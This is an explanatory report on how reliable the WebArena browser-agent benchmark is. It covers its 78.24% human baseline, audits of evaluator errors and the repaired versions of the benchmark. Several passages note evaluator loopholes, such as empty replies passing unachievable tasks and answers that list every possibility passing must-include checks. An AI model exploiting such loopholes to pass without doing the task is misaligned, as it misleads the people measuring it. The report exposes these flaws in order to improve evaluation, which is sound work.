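# WebArena's 78% human baseline and the reliability of its success rates

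## How WebArena works and where the 78.24% human figure comes from

WebArena is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, for AI agents that operate a web browser. Each agent here is a language model plus a harness, the software that shows the model each page and carries out the clicks and typing it chooses. Zhou, Xu and colleagues built the benchmark at Carnegie Mellon University and described it in *WebArena* (2023). Its 812 tasks are phrased as ordinary requests, such as finding out when a customer last bought shampoo. The researchers also asked people to do some of the tasks, and those people completed 78.24% of them. The best agent at the time, built on GPT-4, had a success rate of 14.41%.

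Agents have since caught up with the human figure, which now serves as the score to beat. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent from the Japanese company NEC scored 80.4% on a selection of WebArena tasks, and presents this as exceeding the human baseline. The significance of that comparison depends on what the 78.24% measures. Readers have to piece much of that together from one paragraph of the WebArena paper, two small tables and a page of download links.

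### The sites and the tasks

WebArena's websites are copies that each research team runs on its own machines. To choose them, Zhou and colleagues sorted about 200 examples from their own browsing histories into categories and picked the four most prominent. They built one site per category from open-source software and filled most of them with data sampled from real sites. The first is an online shop with about 90,000 products. The second is a forum with 127,390 posts in 95 sections modelled on Reddit's. The third holds 300 code repositories in a copy of GitLab, a service where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. The fourth is the admin system of an online store, where the owner manages products, orders and reviews. WebArena also includes a map of the northeastern United States, a calculator, a scratchpad, an offline Wikipedia and some user manuals.

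Running copies of websites keeps the test stable, because live sites change their content and block bots. A team can reset a WebArena site to its starting state by restarting it from the original image. The agent begins each task logged in as a user with a history. On the shopping site, that user has placed more than 35 orders over two years, so a question about the last shampoo purchase has an answer.

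The tasks come in three kinds. In information-seeking tasks, the agent must give an answer in words. In navigation tasks, it must reach a certain page, such as the list of merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user. In the remaining tasks, it must change something, for example by posting a question on the forum or deleting a particular reviewer's reviews. According to the first version of Zhou, Xu and colleagues' *WebArena*, from July 2023, the shop, the admin system and GitLab each account for between 22% and 23% of tasks, the map and the forum for about 13% each, and 5.9% of tasks span more than one site.

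Zhou and colleagues wrote the requests as task templates, patterns with blanks to fill. One template is "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one", and different site names turn it into different tasks. The 812 tasks come from 241 templates, a little over three tasks per template on average. Tasks from the same template can differ in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" means copying a single code repository to the user's account. "Fork all repos from Facebook", from the same template, requires finding the right account and then copying each of its repositories.

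Some tasks are unachievable, meaning that nobody can do them on the site, and the correct response is to say so. For example, one task asks for the shop's contact number, which the site doesn't give. About 4% of tasks are unachievable, according to the July 2023 version of the paper. The exact number seems to be 36 of 812, because every success rate that Zhou and colleagues later reported for agents on these tasks is a multiple of 1/36.

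A program called the evaluator marks each finished task as passed or failed. For information-seeking tasks, it compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, it requires an exact match, checks for certain phrases, or uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. For the other tasks, it checks the results of the agent's actions, such as the address of the final page or the text of a new post.

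### The human test

The July 2023 version contains no human test. The project's news log, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *webarena* (an entry in an index of open-source software), dates the comparison with people to 24 October 2023. On the same day, the team announced that it had re-examined the whole dataset and fixed the annotation bugs it found. There is no record of whether the students worked on the tasks before or after those fixes.

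Zhou and colleagues drew one task from each of 170 templates and had five computer science graduate students perform them. A task took 110 seconds on average. The students received guidelines largely the same as the introduction in the agents' prompt, which explained the browser environment, listed the allowed actions and set out rules. Like some of the agents, they were also advised to stop if a task seemed impossible.

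The paper gives no reason for using 170 templates when the benchmark has 241. The likely reason is on the resources page of WebArena (2023), where the team released the students' recordings and wrote that it drew one task "from each template or templates that share similar task semantic". The team probably merged similar templates into 170 groups and drew one task from each, but it has not published a list of the groups.

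The paper prints its results only as percentages. The counts in the last column of this table are a reconstruction by arithmetic.

| Tasks | Success rate in the paper | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.24% | 133 of 170 |
| Information-seeking | 74.68% | 59 of 79 |
| All other kinds | 81.32% | 74 of 91 |
| Achievable | 77.30% | 126 of 163 |
| Unachievable | 100% | 7 of 7 |

Both pairs of counts, 59 and 74 and 126 and 7, add up to 133. No other whole-number split of 170 tasks gives these percentages. The counts fit one scored attempt per task, though the paper does not state this. If all five students had tried every task, there would have been 850 attempts, and each total would have had to be a multiple of five by coincidence. If each task had one attempt and the students divided the work evenly, each student did 34 tasks.

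The resources page lists recordings for 179 tasks, nine more than the 170 in the paper, but repeats the figure of 78.24%. That percentage cannot come from 179 tasks, because 140 successes would give 78.21% and 141 would give 78.77%. Presumably the team scored 170 tasks and released nine extra recordings, but nobody has explained the difference. This matters because Oyamada and colleagues tested their agent on the 179 tasks. If the 170 scored tasks are all among them, the students' success rate on the larger set could be anywhere from 74.3%, if they failed all nine extra tasks, to 79.3%, if they passed all nine.

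### How precise the figure is

A sample of 170 tasks leaves room for luck in the draw. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with the sample. Wilson's formula for a proportion is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 133/170 and n = 170 it runs from 71.4% to 83.8%. The two decimals in "78.24%" therefore suggest far more precision than the test had.

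The range is even wider for parts of the sample, at 64% to 83% on information-seeking tasks and 72% to 88% on the rest. Zhou and colleagues remark that people did worse at information-seeking, which may be true, but a 6.6-point gap between groups this small could easily be chance. People scored 100% on unachievable tasks, but the sample included only seven, so the true rate could be as low as 65%.

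All of these ranges account for the choice of tasks but not the choice of people. Only five students took part, and the paper doesn't report their individual scores, so how much they differed is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that the true success rates of students like these had a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The standard error of the average would then rise from about 3 points to more than 5, and the range would widen to roughly 68% to 89%. The ten-point figure is hypothetical. The real spread could be smaller or larger, and estimating it would require knowing which student did which task.

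### What kind of human score it is

The students' mistakes suggest that a person could score higher than 78% on WebArena. They failed 37 tasks. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the recordings and attributed half of the failures to misread requests, incomplete answers and incomplete executions. For example, students gave the travel distance instead of the travel time, gave a name without the requested email address, or filled in only part of a product's information. In the other half, the execution was off target. Without the first kind of mistake, the students would have completed about 89% of the tasks, and a careful person with time to check the work might well do the same. Some of the 37 failures may not have been mistakes, if the students' results went through the same evaluators as the agents' and those evaluators erred.

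The 78.24% figure is also not an expert score. The five computer science students had probably used GitLab or something like it, but nothing in the paper indicates that any of them had run the back office of an online shop. A store manager could plausibly do better than the students on the admin tasks and worse on GitLab.

The figure comes from five graduate students in one subject, so it does not describe people in general either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI systems with people, calls for a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. WebArena falls well short of this standard on sampling, but its students had nearly the same instructions as the agents, which is not true of many human baselines.

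### Template weighting and task weighting

The students' score and an agent's usual score are also averaged differently. In the human test, every template, or group of similar templates, contributed one task, so each had equal weight. An agent's score is normally its success rate over all 812 tasks, so a template with five tasks counts five times as much as a template with one.

A toy case shows how far the two can drift apart. Take a benchmark with two templates. The first has a single task, which a person always completes; the second has five, all of which the person fails. Weighting by template gives 50%, and weighting by task gives one in six, or 17%. In general, if n is the number of tasks in a template and p the success rate on it, then

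task-weighted score = template-weighted score + Cov(n, p) / mean(n)

where Cov is the covariance, positive when the larger templates are the easier ones and negative when they are the harder ones. The two averages agree only when size and difficulty are unrelated.

On WebArena they do not seem to agree, at least for agents. Oyamada and colleagues compared scores on all 812 tasks with scores on the 179 tasks that have human recordings, and every agent did better on the 179. The NEC agent went from 75.7% to 80.4%, an older system called SteP went from 33.5% to 40.8%, and the smallest gain among the five results was 2.1 points. Because all five results use the same 179 tasks, they count as only one piece of evidence about a single sample. The larger templates may be harder, or the team may by chance have drawn the easier tasks from some templates, as it would have by picking "Fork metaseq" over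 the request to copy everything from Facebook. Unachievable tasks do not explain the difference, since they make up 4.1% of the students' sample and 4.4% of the full set.

If the tasks that are hard for agents are also hard for people, the students would have scored below 78.24% on the full benchmark. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has published a human score on all 812 tasks. Comparing 78.24% with an agent's score on the full benchmark means comparing averages over different tasks with different weights.

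### What is not documented

The most important gap is that neither the paper nor the resources page states who or what decided whether a student had passed. The automatic evaluators may have done so, which would make the comparison with agents even-handed but would carry the evaluators' errors into the human figure. The authors may equally have graded the students by watching the recordings, and a human judge would probably accept a badly formatted answer that a program rejects. The authors did watch recordings to classify the failures, but that does not show how they identified the failures.

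The paper's reporting has other gaps when compared with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models. Researchers following it should report the number of participants in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the time allowed and taken, the resources they could use, and any important differences from the AI's test. Zhou and colleagues report the number, the qualifications and the average time taken, but not recruitment or any time limit. It is unclear whether the students could practise on the sites or look things up elsewhere, or whether they faced a cap similar to the agents' 30-step limit.

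Nobody, including the original team, appears to have repeated the test, and later work reuses its results. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, took human completion times for each task from the released recordings but ran no new trials. Oyamada and colleagues reused the 78.2% figure unchanged.

Researchers could at least regrade the students' work from the recordings. Each file includes its task number, which anyone can use to look up the template, as well as the pages the student saw and the network traffic. Oyamada and colleagues found the automatic evaluators wrong on a "non-trivial fraction" of tasks, so they had three annotators check every verdict on their own agent by hand. No one seems to have published such a check of the students' recordings.

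## How often WebArena marks a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right

Like Oyamada and colleagues, four other teams have examined WebArena's automatic scoring and found mistakes. These include false negatives, which are completed tasks that the evaluator marks as failed, and false positives, which are uncompleted tasks that it marks as passed. In the only audit that counted both, false negatives outnumbered false positives by about three to one, so the scores understated what the agents had done. However, the size of the error differed greatly between agents, and a weak agent's score can be too high.

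### Checks on answers

Exact match, the strictest of the evaluator's three checks on answers, passes an answer only if it is identical to the reference, so a few extra words make a correct answer fail. Zhou and colleagues used it mainly for answers with a standard form, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The evaluator failed it because the answer had to be exactly "Acadia National Park".

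Not everyone would call this the evaluator's mistake. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, count an answer in the wrong format as a real failure if the user specified the format. The question about Maine does not specify one, but the prompt in Zhou and colleagues' harness includes a worked example that ends with a bare price, "$279.49", which hints that short answers are expected. Other harnesses may not include such a hint, so the number of false negatives depends on the harness as well as the evaluator.

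The must-include check passes any answer that contains the reference text. One task asks for the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number, and the answer must contain "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com". The check accepts full sentences, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it ignores words like "not" and does not guard against answers that list every possibility. An agent that named several customers would pass as long as Sean Miller's details were among them, although the user would still not know whose number it was.

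Answer matching can also reject a correct list. One task asks the agent to look at the top ten posts in the forum's books section and list the books from posts that recommend only one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent correctly listed all five books and the evaluator marked the answer wrong. The paper does not name the function responsible, but it was probably must-include, which Zhou and colleagues used mainly for unordered lists. That function rejects a whole list if one title is spelled differently from the reference.

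In a fuzzy match, GPT-4 judges the answer "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", and only "correct" counts as a pass. This helps when an answer can take many forms, such as "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes". But GPT-4 can also accept a wrong answer. One task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. According to Zhu and colleagues, the language model accepted this as correct.

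Zhou and colleagues tested the fuzzy match before relying on it. They compared 40 of its verdicts with their own and agreed with 39, which is consistent with a true agreement rate from 87% to almost 100%. They also generated 900 examples with dates and 900 with durations, written in different formats, and GPT-4 judged all of them correctly. Of the 82 tasks that use GPT-4, 49 have a date or a duration as the answer. To reject the MIT answer, though, GPT-4 had to add two durations and compare the sum with the reference, and the format test involved no addition.

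Unachievable tasks have "N/A" as their reference answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading these tasks also accepts an empty reply, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them, which make up 4.4% of WebArena's tasks.

### Checks on pages

For some navigation tasks, the evaluator checks the address of the page where the agent stops. When the request is to check out the merge requests assigned to the user, the final address must be that of GitLab's merge request list, filtered by the username "byteblaze". None of the four audits describes a particular mistake by this check, but it could mark a right answer wrong. If the agent also sorted the list and the site recorded the sort order in the address, the addresses would no longer match, even though the user would see the right merge requests.

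For tasks that change something on a site, a short program checks the relevant content for certain keywords. One task is to post a question about whether the user needs a car in NYC. The program opens the user's latest post and checks that it is in the "nyc" section and that its text contains "a car in NYC". A post with the text "Do I need a car in New York?" would fail, even though it asks the same question.

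These programs can also pass runs that should fail, because they check only the content relevant to the task. An agent that posted the question in an unrelated section before posting it in the right one would pass despite leaving a stray post. Changes left on the sites by earlier tasks are another risk. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reset the sites before each evaluation and still flagged at least one task in which changes from the preceding run may have carried over.

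### Wrong reference answers

Even a perfect comparison gives the wrong verdict if the reference answer is wrong. The WebArena authors and one outside annotator wrote the reference answers. Two annotators answered each question, and a third decided when they disagreed. They had to carry out each task in full. Three of the authors wrote the programs that check pages.

This procedure catches a slip by one annotator, but not a mistake that both make, such as overlooking the last page of a long list. Zhu and colleagues object that it doesn't guarantee correct answers. The annotation bugs the WebArena team fixed in October 2023 support this objection. ServiceNow later audited all 812 tasks again for WebArena-Verified.

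When a reference answer is wrong, WebArena fails agents that answer correctly and passes agents that make the same mistake as the annotators. Running the agent again does not average out the error, because the reference stays the same. None of the four audits reports how many of WebArena's reference answers are wrong, and their counts of false negatives may combine wrong references with overly strict matching.

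### The audit that checked passes and failures

Lù and colleagues provide the best estimate of how often WebArena's evaluators err. They ran four agents, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, on 100 WebArena tasks, setting some tasks aside for development and reporting results on the rest. Six researchers who work on web agents judged the runs from the screenshots, the actions and the agents' stated reasoning.

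In a study of five benchmarks, experts agreed with 79.0% of the passes given by WebArena's evaluators (precision). The evaluators passed only 53.8% of the runs that the experts considered successful (recall). The study also reports a recall of 55.9% across all five benchmarks.

The paper does not give the underlying counts, but they can be worked out. The success rates fit 78 tasks for three of the agents and 76 for Llama 3.3, which timed out on two tasks. For those 310 runs, only one set of whole-number counts matches the reported precision and recall.

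| | Experts: completed | Experts: not completed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: passed | 64 | 17 | 81 |
| Evaluator: failed | 55 | 174 | 229 |
| Total | 119 | 191 | 310 |

The evaluators and the experts disagreed on 72 of the 310 runs, or 23%. Some of these disagreements may be the experts' mistakes, since a second expert who judged GPT-4o's WebArena runs agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

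The errors did not affect all agents equally:

| Agent | Success rate according to experts | Success rate according to evaluators | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 4.0 |

The evaluators ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. Lù and colleagues do not explain why Claude lost so much more than Qwen2.5-VL. Claude may have answered more often in full sentences, which exact match rejects.

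These rates do not apply directly to the full benchmark. Lù and colleagues drew up to eight tasks from each combination of site and type of check, so rare combinations make up a larger share of their sample than of WebArena's 812 tasks. The 310 runs also cover only 78 tasks, and an evaluator that is wrong on a task may be wrong for all four agents, so the runs provide less information than 310 separate tasks would.

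Using a language model to judge whole runs would still leave errors. Lù and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a judge, and on WebArena it recognised 89.1% of the successful runs, but only 70.2% of the runs it passed were successful. It overestimated the success rate of all four agents.

### The other three audits

Zhu and colleagues looked for the opposite error. They applied a checklist of design flaws to ten benchmarks and concluded that WebArena overestimates performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. They attribute this to answers that list many possibilities and to the language model's grading. They do not show how they calculated the range or state whether it is in percentage points. They also contradict themselves about whether WebArena's creators validated the language model, which they did. Their examples are good evidence that false positives occur, but the range is weak evidence of how often.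 It also leaves out false negatives, so it does not estimate the net error.

Dong and colleagues reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks, including 23 from WebArena. Two language models labelled every run, then two groups of people labelled all the runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed. Five of the 23 WebArena failures (21.7%) were really successes. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 10% to 42%. All 23 runs came from Lù and colleagues' collection, so the result is not independent of their audit, which found that 55 of 229 recorded failures (24%) were successes. The two teams' readings of the same material therefore agree well.

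Gan and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 WebArena tasks. The agent always kept notes on its progress. The four test settings varied whether it also received written guidance on how to do the tasks and whether it could take 15 or 25 steps. People then reviewed every recorded failure. They changed the verdict to a success if, for example, the answer had harmless extra text, listed items in a different order when order did not matter, or was correct in another format. They did not accept half-completed forms or answers without evidence on the page. The review raised the success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points.

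The team ran each task only once per setting, and the paper doesn't report how often reviewers agreed with each other. More seriously, the team reviewed only recorded failures, as Dong and colleagues did in their audit. Such a review can't find wrong answers that were marked right, so it can only raise a score.

False positives could change the result considerably. In the first setting, the evaluator passed 49 tasks, and the review raised the total to 58. Lù and colleagues found in their audit that 21% of passes were wrong. If the same share of these 49 passes were wrong, removing about 10 would leave a true total of about 48, and the original score would have been almost right because the two kinds of error cancelled out. This is only an illustration, since the 21% comes from other agents and tasks.

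### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Two different percentages can describe the same false negatives. One is the share of recorded failures that were really successes. The other is the share of successes that the evaluator rejected, which is the false-negative rate. Gan and colleagues' counts give both:

| Setting | Passes before review | Passes after review | Share of failures that were successes | Share of successes rejected |
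|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 9 of 116 (7.8%) | 9 of 58 (15.5%) |
| Notes and guidance, 15 steps | 49 | 61 | 12 of 116 (10.3%) | 12 of 61 (19.7%) |
| Notes, 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 14 of 122 (11.5%) | 14 of 57 (24.6%) |
| Notes and guidance, 25 steps | 51 | 63 | 12 of 114 (10.5%) | 12 of 63 (19.0%) |

Dong and colleagues' 21.7% is a share of failures, so it is comparable to the percentages in the second-to-last column. The percentages in the last column look similar to it but are not comparable, and are about twice as large as those in the second-to-last column. In Lù and colleagues' audit, the same 55 runs are 24% of the failures and 46% of the successes.

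The share of recorded failures that were actually successes also rises as agents improve, even if the evaluator does not change. Suppose an evaluator rejects 20% of successes and never passes a failure. If an agent completes 20 of 100 tasks, the evaluator rejects 4 of them and records 84 failures, of which 5% were successes. If an agent completes 90 of 100, the evaluator rejects 18 and records 28 failures, of which 64% were successes.

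### Correcting a score

If both error rates are known, a formula links the observed success rate to the true one:

observed = true × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true) × false-positive rate

The false-positive rate here is the share of uncompleted tasks that the evaluator passes. It differs from the share of passes that are wrong. In Lù and colleagues' audit, the false-negative rate was 55/119, or 46.2%, and the false-positive rate was 17/191, or 8.9%. The experts' overall success rate was 119/310, or 38.4%. The formula then gives

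0.3839 × 0.5378 + 0.6161 × 0.0890 = 0.2613

which is the 26.1% that the evaluators reported. To go from an observed rate to a true one, the formula becomes

true = (observed − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate)

and the same numbers lead back to the experts' figure:

(0.2613 − 0.0890) / (1 − 0.4622 − 0.0890) = 0.3839

With these rates, the two kinds of error cancel out when an agent truly completes about 16% of tasks. Weaker agents score too high, because they fail more tasks that the evaluator can pass by mistake, and stronger agents score too low. This is one way Zhu and colleagues could be right about some agents and Lù and colleagues about others. The best agent in the original WebArena paper scored 14.41%, and the formula would lower that to about 12%.

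The correction depends on accurate error rates, which do not transfer well from one agent to another. Applying the average error rates across all four agents to Qwen2.5-VL's observed 29.5% gives an estimated true success rate of 46%, while the experts found 33.3%. Using the same error rates for every agent also cannot correct a wrong ranking, because a higher observed score always produces a higher corrected one, so Qwen2.5-VL would stay ahead of GPT-4o.

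Correcting strong agents' scores with the 2025 error rates can give impossible results. At those rates, an agent that completed every task would score only 53.8%, so any higher score would imply a true success rate above 100%. Correcting such a score requires new error rates, measured by reviewing that agent's own passes and failures.

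## What the repaired versions of WebArena changed

Several teams have tried to remove WebArena's scoring errors by repairing its tasks and evaluators. The most thorough revision is WebArena-Verified, from the business-software company ServiceNow, which El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues described in a December 2025 workshop paper, *WebArena Verified*. They audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected reference answers and replaced the evaluators. Other teams selected a smaller set of tasks, changed the language model that judges answers, or made their own corrections. Scores from these versions are not strictly comparable with each other or with the students' 78.24%, which comes from the original tasks.

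### How WebArena-Verified scores a task

In WebArena-Verified, an agent must finish with a structured answer in JSON, a text format with named fields. One field gives the task type as retrieve, navigate or mutate (change something). Another gives the status, either success or a particular error. A third holds the data the agent found, if the task asked for any. The evaluator compares these fields with the expected values. For many tasks, it also checks a recording of the address, method and response status of every request between the browser and the site.

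ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* shows how its evaluator works with task 108, which asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. In the sample run, the agent gives the type as retrieve and the status as success, and returns 12 orders for "Jan", 7 for "Feb", 5 for "March", 9 for "April" and 5 for "May". The evaluator first normalizes the data to a standard form, so "Jan" becomes "january" and 12 becomes 12.0. It then compares each month and count with the reference answer and passes the run only if all of them match, as they do here. The evaluator has similar conversions for dates, currency, web addresses and coordinates.

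This design addresses the matching errors that the audits found. An agent no longer fails for writing a full sentence, because the data has its own field. An agent that lists every possibility should no longer pass, because the extra entries break the match. The same answer always gets the same verdict, which a language-model judge can't guarantee. The design doesn't fix tasks whose reference answer is wrong.

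The release notes for ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* show how the old checks correspond to the new ones:

| What WebArena checked | What WebArena-Verified checks |
|---|---|
| Text of the answer | Task type, status and normalized data |
| Address of the final page | Network traffic, task type and status |
| Content of a page after a change | Network traffic, task type and status |

WebArena's programs found content through page selectors, which point to a particular page element and can break when the layout changes. Network traffic does not depend on the layout, and researchers can use it to rescore an old run without starting the websites if they saved both the traffic and a structured answer. Most runs from before the release would lack the structured answer, so their scores can't simply be converted.

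Checking traffic can miss successes by agents that do not click through pages. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, an agent that can call a site's programming interface directly. Baya can create the forum post that a task requires, but WebArena-Verified does not count this as a success because Baya never sends the browser request that the evaluator checks for. The researchers therefore combined WebArena-Verified's task wording with WebArena's outcome checks for many tasks, and tested 581 single-site tasks. Their results can be compared with each other, but not directly with scores from either benchmark.

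### Passes that became failures

Some runs that passed under the old rules now fail. In ServiceNow's example, an agent should retrieve data but only opens the page that contains it. ServiceNow says WebArena passed such a run because it checked only the page. WebArena-Verified fails it because the agent reports the task type as "navigate" instead of "retrieve".

The release notes also describe the reverse case, where the task is to open a page but the agent thinks it must find a value there. The agent never finds the value but ends on the right page, so WebArena passes it. An agent that runs out of steps on the right page also passes. Whether these passes were mistakes is debatable, since the user asked for a page and got it. The new rule tests whether the agent understood the request, but it can also fail an agent that did the job and then chose the wrong label.

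Unachievable tasks raise a similar problem, because WebArena accepted "N/A" even from an agent that had barely looked for an answer. In *Handling of Unachievable Tasks*, ServiceNow lists five error codes, such as "not found" and "permission denied", and requires the agent to return the one recorded for the task. It estimates that an agent guessing among M codes is right about 1/M of the time, or 20% with five, which assumes that each code is equally common. If most unachievable tasks have the code "not found", an agent that always chooses it will do much better.

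An agent can also recognise that a task is impossible and still fail by choosing the wrong code. Some of the codes are very similar. In ServiceNow's examples, a user who lacks the admin role needed to delete a project gets "permission denied", while a user whose role can't open the billing page gets "action not allowed". The students who passed all seven unachievable tasks in the human test did not have to make this distinction.

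### Tasks with new instructions

Removing the language-model judge meant rewriting some requests. In *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, ServiceNow shows that task 107, from the same template as task 108, now requires the agent to return a list with a month and a count in each entry. The new wording specifies the answer's format without changing the work.

Other changes alter the task itself. In one template, the agent had to give the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences from its reviews. In the new version, it has to list the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. The new task has a definite answer, but the agent no longer has to decide what counts as a criticism, and complaints in four-star reviews are no longer relevant.

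A clearer answer format does not make every failed answer correct. Task 10 asks for the full addresses of US international airports within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road, and agents interpreted "full address" differently. The new version requires a name, a state and a zip code. ServiceNow's example of the old problem is an agent that gave a long address for Buffalo's airport. However, that agent named only one airport, while ServiceNow's example of a structured answer has two. If the reference answer includes both, the agent's answer was also incomplete.

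### How much the audit changed

El Hattami and colleagues report that WebArena-Verified reduced false negatives by "approximately 11%" on the one baseline agent they evaluated. They do not specify in the abstract whether this is a relative change or a fall in percentage points. A relative reduction of 11% would lower the 46% false-negative rate in Lù and colleagues' audit to 41%, while a reduction of 11 points would lower it to 35%. The result may not carry over to other agents, because Lù and colleagues found that scoring errors lowered some agents' scores far more than others'. It also does not cover false positives, so it does not show whether the agent's score rose or by how much.

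ServiceNow describes the kinds of fault it repaired, but its release pages don't include the number of tasks corrected, in total or by kind. All 812 tasks changed in at least one way, because ServiceNow's *Evaluation* specifies a check on the structured answer for every task. Readers could count the more substantial changes, because the project distributes the original dataset with the new one and gives each task a revision number.

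The websites changed too. ServiceNow's package page, *WebArena-Verified* (2026), reports fixes to known issues in several of the original sites, although the quick-start guide describes them as intact. In February 2026, ServiceNow also released new site images that are up to 92% smaller. Two scores on WebArena-Verified may therefore come from different versions of the tasks, the evaluators or the sites. For both the tasks and the scoring program, the evaluator records the version number and a checksum, a code that changes whenever the file does. If researchers publish these records, readers can check whether two scores used the same tasks and scoring program.

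### Two sizes of hard subset

WebArena-Verified includes a subset of difficult tasks, WebArena-Verified Hard, that is cheaper to run. The subset has 137 tasks in El Hattami and colleagues' abstract but 258 in the public release, so a score on it is ambiguous unless it comes with the number of tasks. The abstract's claim of an 83% cost saving matches the 137-task version, which leaves out 83% of the full benchmark's 812 tasks. The 258-task version leaves out 68%.

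ServiceNow's *Hard Subset* explains how the team chose the 258 tasks. The team estimated each task's difficulty from the runs of eight agents, using a statistical model of how the chance of success depends on the number of steps taken. It then took up to three of the hardest tasks from each category on each site, or up to two where agents usually succeeded, and kept all 48 tasks that span several sites. The limits per category preserve variety but let in easier tasks, and only 48.1% of the subset has a predicted success rate of 20% or less.

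The team left out every task that uses only the map, citing "contamination issues". Map tasks made up about 13% of the original benchmark, so the subset differs from the full set in content as well as difficulty. Scores on the subset can't be compared with scores on all 812 tasks or with the students' 78.24%.

### WebArena-Lite and changes of judge

WebArena-Lite, the set that Gan and colleagues audited, is a corrected selection of 165 WebArena tasks. It was released with VisualAgentBench, a collection of tests for models that handle both text and images. Some scoring errors remained after the corrections, as Gan and colleagues' reviewers found completed tasks that had been recorded as failures.

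The smaller set also gives less precise scores. For an agent that completes half the tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58% on 165 tasks, compared with 47% to 53% on 812. The mix of tasks differs too, so the same agent could score higher on WebArena-Lite than on WebArena.

A team can also change the scoring without changing the tasks by using a different model to judge fuzzy matches. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of more tedious web tasks that follows WebArena's scoring method, uses GPT-4o instead of GPT-4. The original team checked only GPT-4, so its results don't show how accurate a newer judge is. The effect on a WebArena score is limited, however, because only 82 of the 812 tasks use the judge. If a new model reversed 5% of those verdicts, all in the same direction, the score would move by about half a point.

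### The corrections for Surfer 2

H Company, an AI developer, made larger changes when it tested its agent Surfer 2 in October 2025. It replaced the exact-match and must-include checks with five GPT-4.1 judges that decide by majority vote (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, *Surfer 2*, 2025). By its count, 45 tasks used exact match and 176 used must-include, so the change affected about 27% of the benchmark. The judges could raise the score by accepting harmless differences in wording, or lower it by rejecting answers that merely contained the right text.

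The team also corrected 71 tasks by hand, or 8.7% of the total. Its appendix sorts the corrections into five kinds, with one example of each:

| Kind of correction | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong data | Task 50: the order count changed from 24 to 21 |
| Spelling | Task 202: "canlled" became "cancelled" |
| Addresses and task focus | Task 45: the sort setting in an address changed from "created_asc" to "created_date" |
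| Overly strict evaluation | Task 293: a placeholder replaced a specific domain |
| Consistency and format | Task 378: "around" became "near" |

Some of these faults matter more than others. An agent that correctly counted 21 orders would fail task 50 under the old reference answer, but most agents could probably work out what "canlled" meant. The appendix does not give the number of corrections of each kind or list all 71 tasks, so another team can't reproduce the corrected benchmark from it.

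Surfer 2 scored 69.6% with the manual corrections and 67.4% without them. The 2.2-point difference equals about 18 of the 812 tasks, far fewer than the 71 corrected. Many corrections probably did not change the verdict, and some may have turned passes into failures.

The test that produced the 67.4% still used a language model instead of the string checks, so it is not a score on the original benchmark. Andreux and colleagues do not report a score with the original checks, so the effect of replacing them is unknown. They put the error rate of language-model evaluation at 5% to 10%, which would mean 11 to 22 wrong verdicts on 221 tasks. If those errors all raised the score or all lowered it, they would move the overall score by 1.4 to 2.7 points, about as much as the manual corrections did.

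A majority vote helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If each of five judges were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But the five judges are all GPT-4.1. If they all misread an answer in the same way, the vote won't correct the error.

### Results on WebArena-Verified and the missing human score

In *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026), OpenAI reported success rates on WebArena-Verified of 67.3% for GPT-5.4 and 65.4% for the earlier GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 used both screenshots and the page's underlying structure. Its score can't come from a single run of all 812 tasks, because 546 successes would give 67.2% and 547 would give 67.4%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, averaged by template or left out some tasks.

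Academic researchers have used the release in different ways. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses its tasks and evaluator. *Web$hell* (2026) covers only 789 tasks, because the researchers could not download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 need. Leaving them out can change a score by up to 2.8 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the scores of OpenAI's two models.

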